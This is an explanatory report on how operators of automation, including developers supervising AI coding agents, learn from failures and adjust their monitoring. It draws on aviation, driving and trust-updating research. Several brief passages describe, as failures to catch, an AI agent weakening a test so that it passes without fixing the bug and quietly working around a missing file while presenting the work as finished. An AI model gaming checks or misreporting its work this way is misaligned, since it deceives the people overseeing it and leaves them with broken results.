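# How Operators Learn the Limits of Automation from Its Failures, and How That Changes Their Monitoring

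## Supervising automation that sometimes fails

Automation is the use of a machine to do a task that a person used to do. A person, called the operator, usually still watches the machine and steps in when it goes wrong. Airline pilots are operators for most of a flight, and so are drivers while their car steers itself along a motorway. Operators learn some of the limits of their automation from manuals and training, and much of the rest from watching it fail.

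An automation failure occurs when automation gives a wrong output, takes a wrong action or fails to act, whatever the cause. Failures caused by a broken sensor, a programming mistake or a situation the designers didn't anticipate can look identical to the operator. A warning system can fail by a miss, where it doesn't signal a real problem, or by a false alarm, where it signals a problem that doesn't exist.

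### Three operators at work

Suppose a flight crew sets the autopilot to descend to 10,000 feet and level off, but the aircraft keeps descending past that altitude. A pilot has to notice this, work out whether the autopilot is broken or is following a wrongly entered setting, and if necessary level the aircraft by hand. Aviation researchers call this an automation surprise, which happens when the crew expects one behaviour and the automation commands another. According to Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise*, most surprises are a nuisance that adds to the crew's work, but some have helped cause major airline accidents.

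A driver-assistance system keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver is supposed to keep watching. If the lane markings disappear at roadworks and the car starts to drift towards a barrier, the driver may have a second or two to react. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, includes a case study of people supervising Tesla's Autopilot in this way.

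A software developer who uses an AI agent has a slower version of the same job. The agent is a program, built on a language model, that plans and carries out a task in many steps. When asked to fix a bug, it might edit a dozen files, run the tests and report success. The developer can read every changed line, skim the agent's summary, or just check that the tests pass. But the agent may have made the tests pass by weakening one of them, without fixing the bug. No alarm sounds, and the developer may learn of the failure weeks later from a customer. The blog essay *AI and the ironies of automation* treats this arrangement, in which agents do office work while a person monitors them and may intervene, as a new case of a problem that industrial psychologists described more than forty years ago.

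### Why rare failures are hard to handle

The classic description of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. The paper is very short and has been influential. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute that borrows its title, counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited it by November 2016.

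Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" starts with a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Good automation makes both monitoring and taking over harder.

Taking over from automation requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes the output oscillate around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after a long spell of only monitoring, and will probably have to take over when something is wrong with the plant and it needs unusual handling. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades in the same way. When taking over,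 the operator also lacks a feel for what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel, but an operator responding to an alarm does not have that time.

People are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention to an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Alarms can help, but someone still has to notice when the alarm system itself stops working. Keeping a log does not help much either, since operators can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large to control. Bainbridge wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task" when a computer is installed because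 it decides better and faster than people do, since the operator cannot check each decision as the computer makes it and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

Operators do catch automation failures, but in experiments recounted by Strauch, Wickens and Kessel found that people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automatic controller. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (2022) describes the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which the supervisor of a highly automated system becomes less able to detect its errors and take over.

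Suppose an AI agent gets one task in 200 wrong and a developer reviews ten tasks a day. The developer will encounter a failure about once every 20 working days. If a better agent gets only one task in 2,000 wrong, the gap grows to 200 working days, which is most of a working year. The developer then has very little practice at catching failures and very little evidence of what they look like. The 2022 review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls this general pattern the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively.

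More reliable automation can still be safer even when its operator catches a smaller share of its failures. Suppose the developer catches 80% of the first agent's failures and only 40% of the second's. The first agent then lets one bad result through in every 1,000 tasks, and the second lets through one in about 3,300. The lower detection rate is a serious problem where one uncaught failure can be a disaster, as in a cockpit, and where people have counted on the operator to catch it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

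### Detecting, understanding and correcting

The operator's work after automation fails is called error management, which McBride, Rogers and Fisk (2014) define in a systematic review as the process of detecting, understanding and correcting errors. In the cockpit example, the pilot detects the error by noticing that the aircraft has gone below 10,000 feet. The pilot then finds out why, for instance that the autopilot was in a different mode from the one the crew believed they had selected, and corrects the error by levelling the aircraft.

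These steps need not all happen, or happen in that order. A driver who grabs the wheel at the roadworks corrects the error first and may or may not wonder about it afterwards. A developer may see that an agent's result is wrong, discard it and do the work by hand without knowing what went wrong. Understanding is the step that a busy person can most easily skip, and researchers have often neglected it too. In *Flight Deck Disturbance Management*, Nikolic and Sarter (2007) put 12 airline pilots in a simulator to see how they diagnosed and recovered from breakdowns in their coordination with the automation. Most earlier work had dealt with detection. Yet the 2017 review *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* still listed the detection of a supervised system's errors among the understudied topics, after half a century of research on how people monitor performance.

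McBride and colleagues sort the influences on error management into four groups of variables: automation, person, task and emergent. Automation variables include how often the automation fails and how clearly it shows what it is doing. The operator's training is a person variable. Task variables include the consequences of a mistake and how much work it takes to check. Emergent variables arise when a particular person uses particular automation for a particular task, and the usual examples are trust and workload. A designer cannot set an operator's workload directly, because it depends on how the other variables combine at the time.

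Earlier work on monitoring had identified the same influences. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in their account of how people use and misuse automation, named workload, the reliability and consistency of the automation, and the salience of its indicators. McBride and colleagues used the four groups partly to pick out the variables that design and training could change.

McBride and colleagues' definition of error management ends with correction. Yet two developers can detect, understand and repair the same weakened test equally well and still differ the following week. One now knows that this agent may tamper with a test when it cannot fix a bug, and looks at the tests first, while the other has put the episode down to bad luck. Writers on errors in organisations count this later learning as part of the process. *The interrelatedness of error prevention and error management* (2023) defines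 error management as a quick response to limit the damage and learning that prevents future errors. For operators of automation, this report calls the later step "integration", meaning that the operator builds the failure into what they believe about the automation. The label is for convenience and does not come from McBride and colleagues' definition.

### What operators believe and what they do

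Integration changes the operator's mental model, a working picture of what the automation does, how it does it, and under what conditions it fails. The model need not include the engineering. Decision Research notes that pilots must know how the system gets its information, what it controls and what targets it is set to reach, but can manage without the details of the software.

Two parts of the operator's mental model matter most for deciding when to step in. The reliability estimate is the operator's belief about how often the automation is right. The error boundary is the line between the cases it handles correctly and those it gets wrong, which the operator may understand well or poorly. Two coding agents might each get 90% of tasks right, but one fails unpredictably, while the other fails only on tasks that involve time zones, which make up a tenth of the work, and gets all of those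 wrong. An operator who knows only the 90% figure will treat the agents identically, but one who knows the second agent's error boundary can catch every failure by checking only the time-zone tasks. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a person and an AI system will perform together. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) likewise argues that their joint performance also depends on the person's ability to detect errors and to form an accurate understanding of how the system behaves.

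Trust is the attitude that makes an operator willing to depend on the automation under uncertainty. Reliance and monitoring are behaviors. An operator relies on the automation by using it, accepting its output or leaving it unchecked, and monitors it by looking at the automation, its output or the raw information to catch failures. Calibration is how closely the operator's beliefs or reliance match the automation's actual reliability. An operator who thinks an agent is right 99% of the time, when it is right 95% of the time, expects one failure in 100 tasks and gets about five. An operator is complacent if they monitor less than the failure rate and the consequences of failure warrant, though researchers dispute how to establish that someone is complacent.

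Operators who trust automation more do not necessarily monitor it less. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid proposed a diagnosis, which the student could accept at once or first verify by opening the relevant tank levels, flow rates and graphs. One group worked for two hours with an aid that gave 20 correct diagnoses in a row. Their trust in it started high and rose further over the first three half-hour blocks, but they still opened 92.0% of the information needed to check it. The experimenters had warned them to always cross-check, which probably explains much of this, though workplaces give such instructions too. For example, a pilot may trust an autopilot completely and still scan the instruments because procedure requires it.

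A second group received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start. Their trust fell sharply, then partly recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses again. But their checking averaged 97.4% over the session, significantly more than in the first group, and did not change significantly from block to block. A trust questionnaire given late in the session would therefore have been a poor guide to how the failure had changed these students' behaviour.

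### The learning loop

Reichenbach and colleagues designed their experiment around two feedback loops. In the first, correct advice raises trust, so the operator puts less effort into checking, and when nothing bad happens, checks even less. In the second, a failure lowers trust and the operator checks more again. Combined with the steps of error management, these loops form a cycle. The operator notices a failure, explains it and corrects it. Their beliefs about the automation change, and then so does their checking, which determines which failures they notice next.

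At the end of the experiment, the aid gave every student a wrong diagnosis, including two further groups who had worked with it for only half an hour. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one earlier failure. This is one form of the first-failure effect, in which operators respond worse to the first failure they meet than to later ones.

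Less checking cannot fully explain why students accepted the wrong diagnosis, though. Five of the 11 who accepted it had opened every reading they needed to reject it, and four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in.

This cycle starts only if the operator notices the failure. An operator who accepts a wrong output and never learns it was wrong counts it as a success, so they trust the automation more and check it less, just as they would after a correct output.

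## Which failures operators can learn from

Operators can learn from a failure only if it happens while they are using the automation, they see it or later hear of its consequences, and they attribute it to the right cause. Many failures don't meet all three conditions, and the ones that do can mislead operators about what the automation gets wrong.

### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose an AI agent has completed 300 tasks without a failure. If it fails at a rate *p*, and one task's result doesn't affect the next, the chance of completing *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set that chance to 5%:

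(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean tasks, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. An agent with a failure rate above 1% would get through 300 tasks without a failure less than 5% of the time, so the record is good evidence against rates that high. It is very weak evidence against lower rates, because an agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks would get through 300 without a failure about 74% of the time.

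Operators can go a long time without seeing a rare failure. If an agent fails on one in 1,000 tasks, the chance of at least one failure in 500 tasks is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, so most developers who have given it 500 tasks will never have seen it fail. They would need about 3,000 tasks, or 300 working days at ten tasks a day, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

The rule also assumes that future tasks will resemble past ones. If none of the 300 tasks involved time zones, the record contains no direct evidence about how the agent handles time zones, and more tasks without them would not provide any.

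People may also be slow to notice that failures have become more common. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyzes an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2026) in which 60 people worked with an aid that could become 5% or 10% less reliable without warning. It estimates how large a drop in reliability was needed for half the participants to report a failure. This threshold fell the longer people monitored the aid, but after 80 and 100 trials it was still higher for an aid that began at 90% reliability than for one that began at 75%.

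If people simply counted errors, we would expect the opposite, because five extra errors in 100 trials should stand out more against the usual ten than against the usual 25. Perhaps people who start with a good aid check it less, or dismiss the extra errors as bad luck.

### Checking only some of the output

So far the arithmetic has assumed that the operator notices every failure. Suppose instead that an agent produces 100 outputs, five of which are wrong, and the operator checks 20 of them at random. On average, the operator will find one failure. If they divide that by all 100 outputs, they will estimate a failure rate of 1%. Dividing by the 20 outputs they checked gives the correct estimate of 5%.

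Counting the 80 unchecked outputs as correct is a mistake, because about four of them are wrong. The operator also has a 32% chance of finding no failures in the 20 checks, and may then conclude that the agent doesn't fail.

Selective checking weakens the rule of three in the same way. An operator who has given an agent 300 tasks and checked one in five has a clean record of only 60 tasks. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 3/60, or 5%, rather than the 1% the operator may assume.

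Operators rarely choose what to check at random. A developer who reads only the outputs that look suspicious will find more failures per check than one who samples at random, so dividing failures by checks overstates the failure rate. The developer will also miss failures in outputs that look fine. Checking suspicious outputs can be a sensible way to catch failures, but an operator who also wants to measure how often they happen needs to check a few ordinary-looking outputs.

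### How visible the failure is

Operators can miss a failure that has few visible signs, even when they are watching. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) reviews the research on how people detect failures in automation they are monitoring. In one of the clearest and oldest comparisons, Vreuls and colleagues (1968) had pilots fly final approaches in a simulator with an autopilot that sometimes failed. In some failures the autopilot went dead, and in others it steered the aircraft slowly off course, at a quarter of a degree per second.

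The pilots missed 39 of the 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead (18%), but only 5 of the 216 in which it drifted (2%). Without a caution light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice a dead autopilot and 7.2 seconds to notice a drifting one. A drift produces movement the pilot can see, whereas a dead autopilot may leave the aircraft roughly where it should be until something disturbs it. The pilots missed fewer failures when they had a caution light, so the lack of a cue caused much of the difficulty.

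Beringer and Harris (1997), whose study Gawron also describes, found an even wider spread in response times among 24 pilots. The pilots responded within about 1 to 5 seconds when the autopilot suddenly rolled the aircraft, but took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes when the attitude indicator began to drift slowly.

AI agents can fail quietly too. An agent that can't find a file it needs might stop and report the problem, or it might work around the missing file and hand over something that looks finished. A developer who reads only the agent's summary has no independent warning of such a workaround, because the agent that failed also wrote the summary.

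### Misses and false alarms

False alarms are usually easier to notice than misses, because a false alarm comes with a light or a sound and a miss does not. Researchers have long argued about which damages operators' trust more, but the two are hard to compare fairly because their consequences often differ too.

Sanchez (2006), in *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, set the same penalty for misses and false alarms. Participants sat at a simulated farm vehicle with a system that was supposed to warn them of deer. They could check the view outside by holding down a key, but while they held it they couldn't work on a second task, keeping a drifting square inside a box. They lost an acre if they hit a deer, and they lost the same amount if they swerved for a false alarm, because swerving also made them hit something.

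Sanchez tested 60 younger adults, 60 older adults and 20 young men who had driven farm vehicles. The main session lasted an hour and contained 240 events of 15 seconds each. The warning system got 11 of them wrong, so it was 95.4% reliable. Half the participants experienced ten misses followed by one false alarm, and the other half experienced ten false alarms followed by one miss.

Each group learned when to doubt the alarm. People who had experienced false alarms looked outside more often when the alarm was on, and people who had experienced misses looked outside more often when it was silent. This was a sensible response to the failures they had seen, but ten failures of one type seem to have made people worse at catching a failure of the other. Only 17 of the 140 participants (12.1%) caught the final error, which was of the other type, whereas participants caught 54% of the earlier errors.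 Fatigue may explain part of the drop, since the error of the other type always came last.

Sanchez, Rogers, Fisk and Rovira published these patterns in a 2014 journal article, *Understanding reliance on automation*. It reports the same experiment without the 20 participants who had farming experience, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

The effect on trust was less straightforward. Sanchez had expected false alarms to reduce trust more because they are more noticeable, but participants who experienced misses reported lower trust. The two groups' estimates of the system's reliability did not differ significantly. Earlier findings were also mixed. In a driving simulator, Gupta and colleagues (2001) found lower trust in a system that tended to sound too early than in one that tended to sound too late. In a simulated drone-control task, Dixon and Wickens (2003) found that people rated a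 system that missed problems as less reliable than one that raised false alarms.

Workload may explain some of this. In Sanchez's experiment the alarm was silent for about three-quarters of the session, so participants trying to catch misses had to keep looking outside for most of the hour. Those checking for false alarms had to look only when the alarm went off. The penalty in acres was the same for both errors, but guarding against misses took much more effort.

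In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) gave 68 participants a collision-avoidance aid whose misses and false alarms were equally noticeable. Trust fell by a similar amount for both types of error, but participants followed the aid's warnings more often if it was prone to misses, and depended on its silence more often if it was prone to false alarms. The type of error therefore seems to determine which signals people doubt, while the damage to trust depends more on how noticeable the errors are and how much work they create.

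Timing also affected what people remembered. Sanchez gave some participants all ten of the main errors in the first half of the hour-long session, some all ten in the second half, and some a spread across the whole hour. At the end, trust was lowest among those whose errors had come in the second half. Their reliability estimates were lower too, though mainly among the older adults. People may give recent errors more weight, or the 30 minutes of perfect performance at the start may have raised this group's expectations and made the later errors more of a shock. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

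### Finding out what happened

Sanchez's participants had a great advantage over most operators because they would learn about every deer they missed, even if they never looked outside. Within 15 seconds of a miss, the word "collision" appeared on the screen and a counter showed the lost acre.

People seem to use such feedback when they get it. In an experiment with 125 participants, Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, found that people adjusted their behaviour from trial to trial, and responded separately to the accuracy of alarms and the accuracy of silence. In a meta-analysis of earlier studies, Schuler also found weak evidence (*p* = 0.08) that checking was more sensitive to errors during silence than to errors during alarms.

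Operators may not learn this well at work, where the outcome may arrive months later or reach someone else. If a customer complains about a bug to a support team, or a colleague fixes it without telling anyone, the developer who accepted the agent's code may never hear about it.

The operator's own response can also hide whether the automation failed. Suppose a driver brakes because of a collision warning and no collision follows. The warning may have been false, or the braking may have prevented the crash. Likewise, a developer who throws away a suspicious piece of code never learns whether it would have worked. An operator who acts on every warning without checking its cause can go years without learning how many were false.

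### Deciding what caused the failure

Operators can draw different lessons from the same failure, depending on what they blame for it, and only some of those lessons will help prevent the next one. If an agent deletes the wrong file, the developer might blame the agent and trust it less. They might instead blame their own unclear instructions, write more carefully next time, and trust the agent as much as before. Or they might blame an unusual folder structure, and either dismiss the failure as a fluke or watch for similar folders in future.

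Operators' beliefs about whether a fault is permanent also matter. In Sanchez's study, the participants with farming experience checked alarms more often than the other younger adults. Most of those who had experienced only misses kept checking the alarms throughout the hour, even though every alarm until the last few minutes had been correct. Sanchez suggests that farmers are used to machinery that seldom goes wrong unless something has broken for good, so they may have taken any error as a sign of lasting damage. Or they may have better understood the consequences of hitting something with a real harvester. Sanchez didn't ask them why they checked, so his explanation is plausible but untested.

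*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) tested what happens when people are told in advance why automation might fail. Students judged whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated detector. They initially expected the detector to be reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation was that the detector responded to human-like shapes, so it could sometimes mistake things such as the shading from a tree for a person.

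The explanation made students trust and depend on the detector more. This corrected an overreaction when the detector was good, but the explanation also increased both when the extra trust was unwarranted. According to Schuler, Dzindolet's group considered trust inappropriate if the automation was less accurate than the person would be alone.

I think the reason is not hard to see.

An operator who knows that shadows can cause the detector to make errors still doesn't know how often they do. This knowledge helps the operator catch errors only if they can recognise which shadows on a slide are likely to cause them. Otherwise, it mainly makes the errors seem excusable.

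### When coincidence confirms the wrong cause

Operators often test an explanation by acting on it and seeing whether the problem goes away. This usually works, but it can seriously mislead them when something else changes at the same moment. Besnard, Greathead and Baxter (2004), in *When mental models go wrong*, analyse an air crash in which this happened.

On 8 January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737 was climbing out of London towards Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The engine began to surge, the aircraft shuddered, and the pilots smelled burning. Trimble (1990), the investigator in charge, gives the official account in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*. When the commander asked which engine was causing the trouble, the first officer replied, "It's the le... It's the right one." The commander told him to throttle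 it back. The first officer disconnected the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, and closed the throttle of the healthy right engine.

The shuddering stopped within a second or two, and both pilots took this as proof that they had found the damaged engine. Trimble concluded that the left engine most probably stopped surging because the crew had disconnected the autothrottle, which they did at almost the same time as the change they credited.

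Further events seemed to support the crew's explanation. About two minutes after the vibration began, they shut down the right engine, and the commander recalled that the smoke and smell then cleared. The left engine appeared to run normally at reduced power during the descent. It failed 2.4 nautical miles from the runway, when the crew increased power for the landing. The aircraft hit the embankment of a motorway near Kegworth, and 47 people died.

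The left engine's vibration indicator was evidence against the pilots' explanation. It stayed at the top of its scale for about three minutes, but neither pilot noticed it. The commander seems to have known, probably from flying an earlier type of aircraft, that older vibration indicators performed poorly, and his 737 training had not drawn his attention to the improvement in newer ones. Trimble also found that the pilots had reacted too quickly, before they had positive evidence of which engine was at fault.

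The failure at Kegworth was in an engine, not the autothrottle, but the case is relevant because it shows how the pilots learned the wrong lesson. Besnard and colleagues argue that when events happen in the order an operator expects, the operator may assume that one caused the other and become more confident in a false mental model. The pilots' inference was understandable, because closing the right engine's throttle would probably have stopped the shuddering if that engine had been damaged. But they needed a test that would have given a different result if they were wrong. Trimble notes that, without a clear indication from the instruments, the commander would have reduced power on each engine in turn to find the source of the vibration.

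A developer can make the same mistake with much less at stake. Suppose an agent fails a task 30% of the time, more or less at random. After one failure, the developer rewords the instructions and runs the task again. Even if the new wording makes no difference, the second run has a 70% chance of succeeding, and the developer may then conclude that the old wording caused the failure. Running both versions several times would be a better test, but few people bother once the task has worked.

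### Learned carelessness

Success can also teach operators to skip checks. The German psychologists Dieter Frey and Stefan Schulz-Hardt developed a theory of learned carelessness in the 1990s to describe how this happens. Someone takes a shortcut, saves time or effort, and suffers no harm. The saving acts as a reward, so they are more likely to take the shortcut again. With repetition, the shortcut becomes a habit, and they may stop looking for signs of danger.

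Suppose an agent fails once in 200 tasks on average, and a developer skips the five-minute check on all 50 tasks in a week. This saves more than four hours, and the chance that none of the 50 tasks fails is 0.995⁵⁰, or 78%. Most developers who try the shortcut for a week will therefore save that time without letting a failure through.

Skipping checks can be reasonable. Checking all 200 tasks would take nearly 17 hours and find about one failure, so if a failure takes only an hour to fix, the developer should probably skip most of the checks. But the same habit develops when a failure would take a month to fix, because the developer notices the time saved every day and doesn't see the consequences until something goes wrong.

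Learned carelessness can develop even in operators who know that the automation is imperfect. A developer may know that the agent sometimes fails, and even tell colleagues to check its work, but still skip the checks out of habit. Discovering a failure late will do little to break the habit, because by the time a customer reports it three months later, the developer may have skipped hundreds of other checks without apparent harm.

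## How each success or failure changes the reliability estimate

An operator who notices a failure and blames the automation for it still has to decide how far to lower their reliability estimate. Suppose an agent gets 50 tasks right and the next one wrong. If nothing about the agent or its work has changed, it is probably still right well over 90% of the time. But if the files it works on changed format that morning, the 50 successes are out of date and more failures are coming. The failure looks the same in both cases, so operators who react strongly to every failure will often mistake bad luck for a change, while those who react weakly will be slow to notice when the automation has got worse.

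### Asking for an estimate after every outcome

Most experiments measure people's opinion of automation once, or after a block of many outcomes, which hides how each outcome changed it. Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues (2022), in *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability*, asked participants to estimate reliability after every outcome, and did the same in a companion paper that year. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, pooled the three experiments from those two papers to test competing accounts of how people learn.

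The participants were 260 undergraduates, 240 of whom were included in the later analysis. Each saw a map of the sea with small white circles for vessels. When the program highlighted a vessel, the participant used a set of rules to sort it into one of six types, such as cargo vessel, and rated their confidence. An automated aid then recommended a type, which the participant could accept or reject. Finally, the participant saw the correct answer alongside their own and the aid's, and was asked, "what is the probability that the automation's next classification will be correct?" They answered on a slider from 0 to 100%, which reset to 50% before each new judgement.

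The aid's reliability shifted without warning in seven of the eight conditions:

| Experiment | Condition | How often the aid was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High reliability | 90% for 40 vessels, then 75% for 80 |
| 1 | Low reliability | 60% for 40 vessels, then 75% for 80 |
| 2 | Start-high | 95%, 55%, 95%, 55%, for 40 vessels each |
| 2 | Start-low | 55%, 95%, 55%, 95%, for 40 vessels each |
| 2 | Constant | 75% for all 160 vessels |
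| 3 | Large drop | 90% for 40 vessels, 30% for 40, 90% for 80 |
| 3 | Medium drop | 90% for 40 vessels, 50% for 40, 90% for 80 |
| 3 | Small drop | 90% for 40 vessels, 70% for 40, 90% for 80 |

The researchers gave a starting figure only to the participants in Experiment 3, telling them that the aid had been 90% reliable in the past.

On average, people's estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability, but they lagged behind it and never fully caught up. Hutchinson and colleagues found that people who had been through a period of low reliability gave lower estimates later, when the aid was highly reliable again.

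Some of the lag was unavoidable. If errors are independent, an aid that is right 90% of the time will make two or more errors in about 19% of groups of eight answers. When the aid in Experiment 1 fell from 90% to 75% reliability and began making two errors in every eight answers, even an ideal observer would have needed several groups of eight to be confident that it had got worse.

The strong effect of the latest outcome is harder to justify. People gave noticeably higher estimates just after the aid had been right than just after it had been wrong. But as long as the true reliability stayed the same, the latest outcome was a poor guide to the next. The researchers had fixed the number of correct answers in each group of eight or ten vessels, so a failure made the next answer slightly more likely to be right. The participants didn't know this, but nothing they had seen suggested that failures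 came in runs.

The same people therefore reacted too much to single outcomes and too slowly to lasting changes, and a good account of their learning has to explain both.

### Rules for updating an estimate

Each model that Strickland and colleagues tested predicts the participant's next estimate from the sequence of the aid's right and wrong answers, allowing for some random noise in where the participant puts the slider. Here *r*ₜ is the estimate after outcome *t*, and *A*ₜ is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong.

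**Bayesian updating** treats reliability as a fixed quantity that the person gradually pins down. The person starts with a belief equivalent to having already seen *p* successes and *q* failures. After *t* outcomes, of which *C* were correct, the estimate is

*r*ₜ = (*p* + *C*) / (*p* + *q* + *t*)

Someone who starts with *p* = 8 and *q* = 2 expects the aid to be right 80% of the time. Ten successes raise this to 18/20, or 90%, and a failure then lowers it to 18/21, or 86%. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model, because a beta distribution describes the person's uncertainty about the reliability. The estimate depends only on the totals, so ninety successes followed by ten failures give the same estimate as ten failures followed by ninety successes. Ignoring the order makes sense only if the aid's reliability can't change.

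**The delta rule** moves the estimate part of the way towards each new outcome:

*r*ₜ = *r*ₜ₋₁ + *α*(*A*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, or how far the outcome was from what the person expected. The learning rate *α* sets how much of that error the person corrects. If the estimate is 0.80 and *α* is 0.10, a failure lowers it by 0.08 and a success raises it by 0.02. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

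*r*ₜ = (1 − *α*)ᵗ*r*₀ + *α*[*A*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*A*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *α*)²*A*ₜ₋₂ + …]

so the estimate is an average in which older outcomes count for less. With *α* = 0.10, a person who begins at 0.50 ends up at about 0.35 after ninety successes and then ten failures, but at almost 1.00 if the failures come first. This could explain why trust in Sanchez's deer-warning system was lowest among people whose errors had come in the second half of the session.

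**The two-kernel delta rule** runs two delta rules side by side. They begin at the same value, but one has a low learning rate and the other a high one. Call the resulting estimates *S*ₜ (slow) and *F*ₜ (fast). The person reports *S*ₜ as long as the two are close, and *F*ₜ when they differ by more than a threshold *T*:

*r*ₜ = *S*ₜ if |*F*ₜ − *S*ₜ| ≤ *T*, and *F*ₜ otherwise

A large gap means that recent outcomes look very different from older ones, which is a reason to suspect that the aid has changed.

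**Memory sampling** replaces the running average with a single recollection. In one version, the person recalls the outcome from *i* steps back with probability *α*(1 − *α*)ⁱ, or else their initial belief, and answers from that memory alone. The average answer is the same as under the delta rule, but individual answers vary far more. In another version, the person uses the latest outcome with some fixed probability, and otherwise the average of all outcomes so far. In a third, called contingent sampling, the person looks for patterns. If the aid has just been right and then wrong, the person recalls earlier times when the same sequence occurred and averages the outcomes that followed.

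In the **"if it ain't broke" model**, which Gallistel and colleagues proposed in 2014, people keep their reliability estimate until recent outcomes are too surprising under it. They then consider whether reliability changed at some earlier moment, called a change point. If the evidence for a new change point passes a separate threshold, they add it and estimate reliability only from the outcomes since. Otherwise, they reconsider the last change point they added and may remove it if they decide it was a mistake.

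A change point can alter the estimate greatly. Suppose an aid gets 36 of its first 40 answers right and then only five of the next ten. Starting from *p* = *q* = 1, a person who pools all 50 outcomes estimates (1 + 41)/(2 + 50), or 81%. A person who places a change point after the fortieth outcome counts only the last ten and estimates (1 + 5)/(2 + 10), or 50%.

Strickland and colleagues also included a model with no learning at all, in which the estimate stays at *r*₀ apart from noise.

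### What fitted best

The models have different numbers of adjustable parameters, so comparing them on fit alone would be unfair. Strickland and colleagues compared them on the Bayesian information criterion, *k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*, where *L* is the likelihood of the person's judgements under the model, *n* is the number of judgements and *k* is the number of parameters. Lower scores are better. The two-kernel rule has two more parameters than the ordinary delta rule, which adds about ten points to its score for each participant.

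The two-kernel rule still had the best total score in seven of the eight conditions. In the start-low condition, it came second to memory sampling in proportion to recency. One participant with very unusual answers accounted for much of that result, and without that participant the two-kernel rule came first.

The ordinary delta rule did fairly well, but at the learning rates that fitted best, it underestimated the effect of the latest outcome. A higher rate fixed this but made the estimates track the aid's long-run reliability poorly. No single rate could reproduce both the strong reaction to the latest outcome and the lag in the estimates. The Bayesian model did poorly because it gives the latest outcome no special weight. Contingent sampling did very poorly because the aid was slightly less likely to be right just after a success than just after a failure. A person who relied on that pattern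 would not have become more optimistic after each success, but the participants did.

### Two failures in a row

In Experiment 1's high-reliability condition, the parameters averaged 0.78 for the starting estimate, 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the threshold. Suppose someone with these values sees ten successes, then two failures, then another success.

Each success closes 3% of the slow estimate's distance from 1, and 35% of the fast estimate's. After ten successes, the slow estimate is

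1 − 0.22 × 0.97¹⁰ = 0.838

and the fast estimate is

1 − 0.22 × 0.65¹⁰ = 0.997

The gap is 0.159, below the threshold, so the person reports the slow estimate. Each failure then multiplies the slow estimate by 0.97 and the fast one by 0.65:

| After | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Gap | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0 | 0.78 |
| Ten successes | 0.838 | 0.997 | 0.159 | 0.84 |
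| First failure | 0.813 | 0.648 | 0.165 | 0.81 |
| Second failure | 0.788 | 0.421 | 0.367 | 0.42 |
| One success | 0.795 | 0.624 | 0.171 | 0.79 |

The first failure lowers the estimate by less than three points because the person treats it as bad luck. The second pushes the gap past the threshold, and the reported estimate halves. One success then narrows the gap and restores almost all of the loss. A Bayesian who also started at 0.78, with a prior belief weighted as heavily as ten outcomes, would go from 0.89 to 0.85 after the first failure, 0.81 after the second, and 0.82 after the success.

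These figures only illustrate the mechanism, because they are group means, and a person with average parameters won't necessarily behave like the average person, particularly when a threshold is involved. The fitted starting estimates are also doubtful. They were 0.78 in the high-reliability group and 0.58 in the low-reliability group, though neither group had yet seen the aid do anything. Plots of the first few judgements suggest that the model somewhat overestimated the initial difference between the groups.

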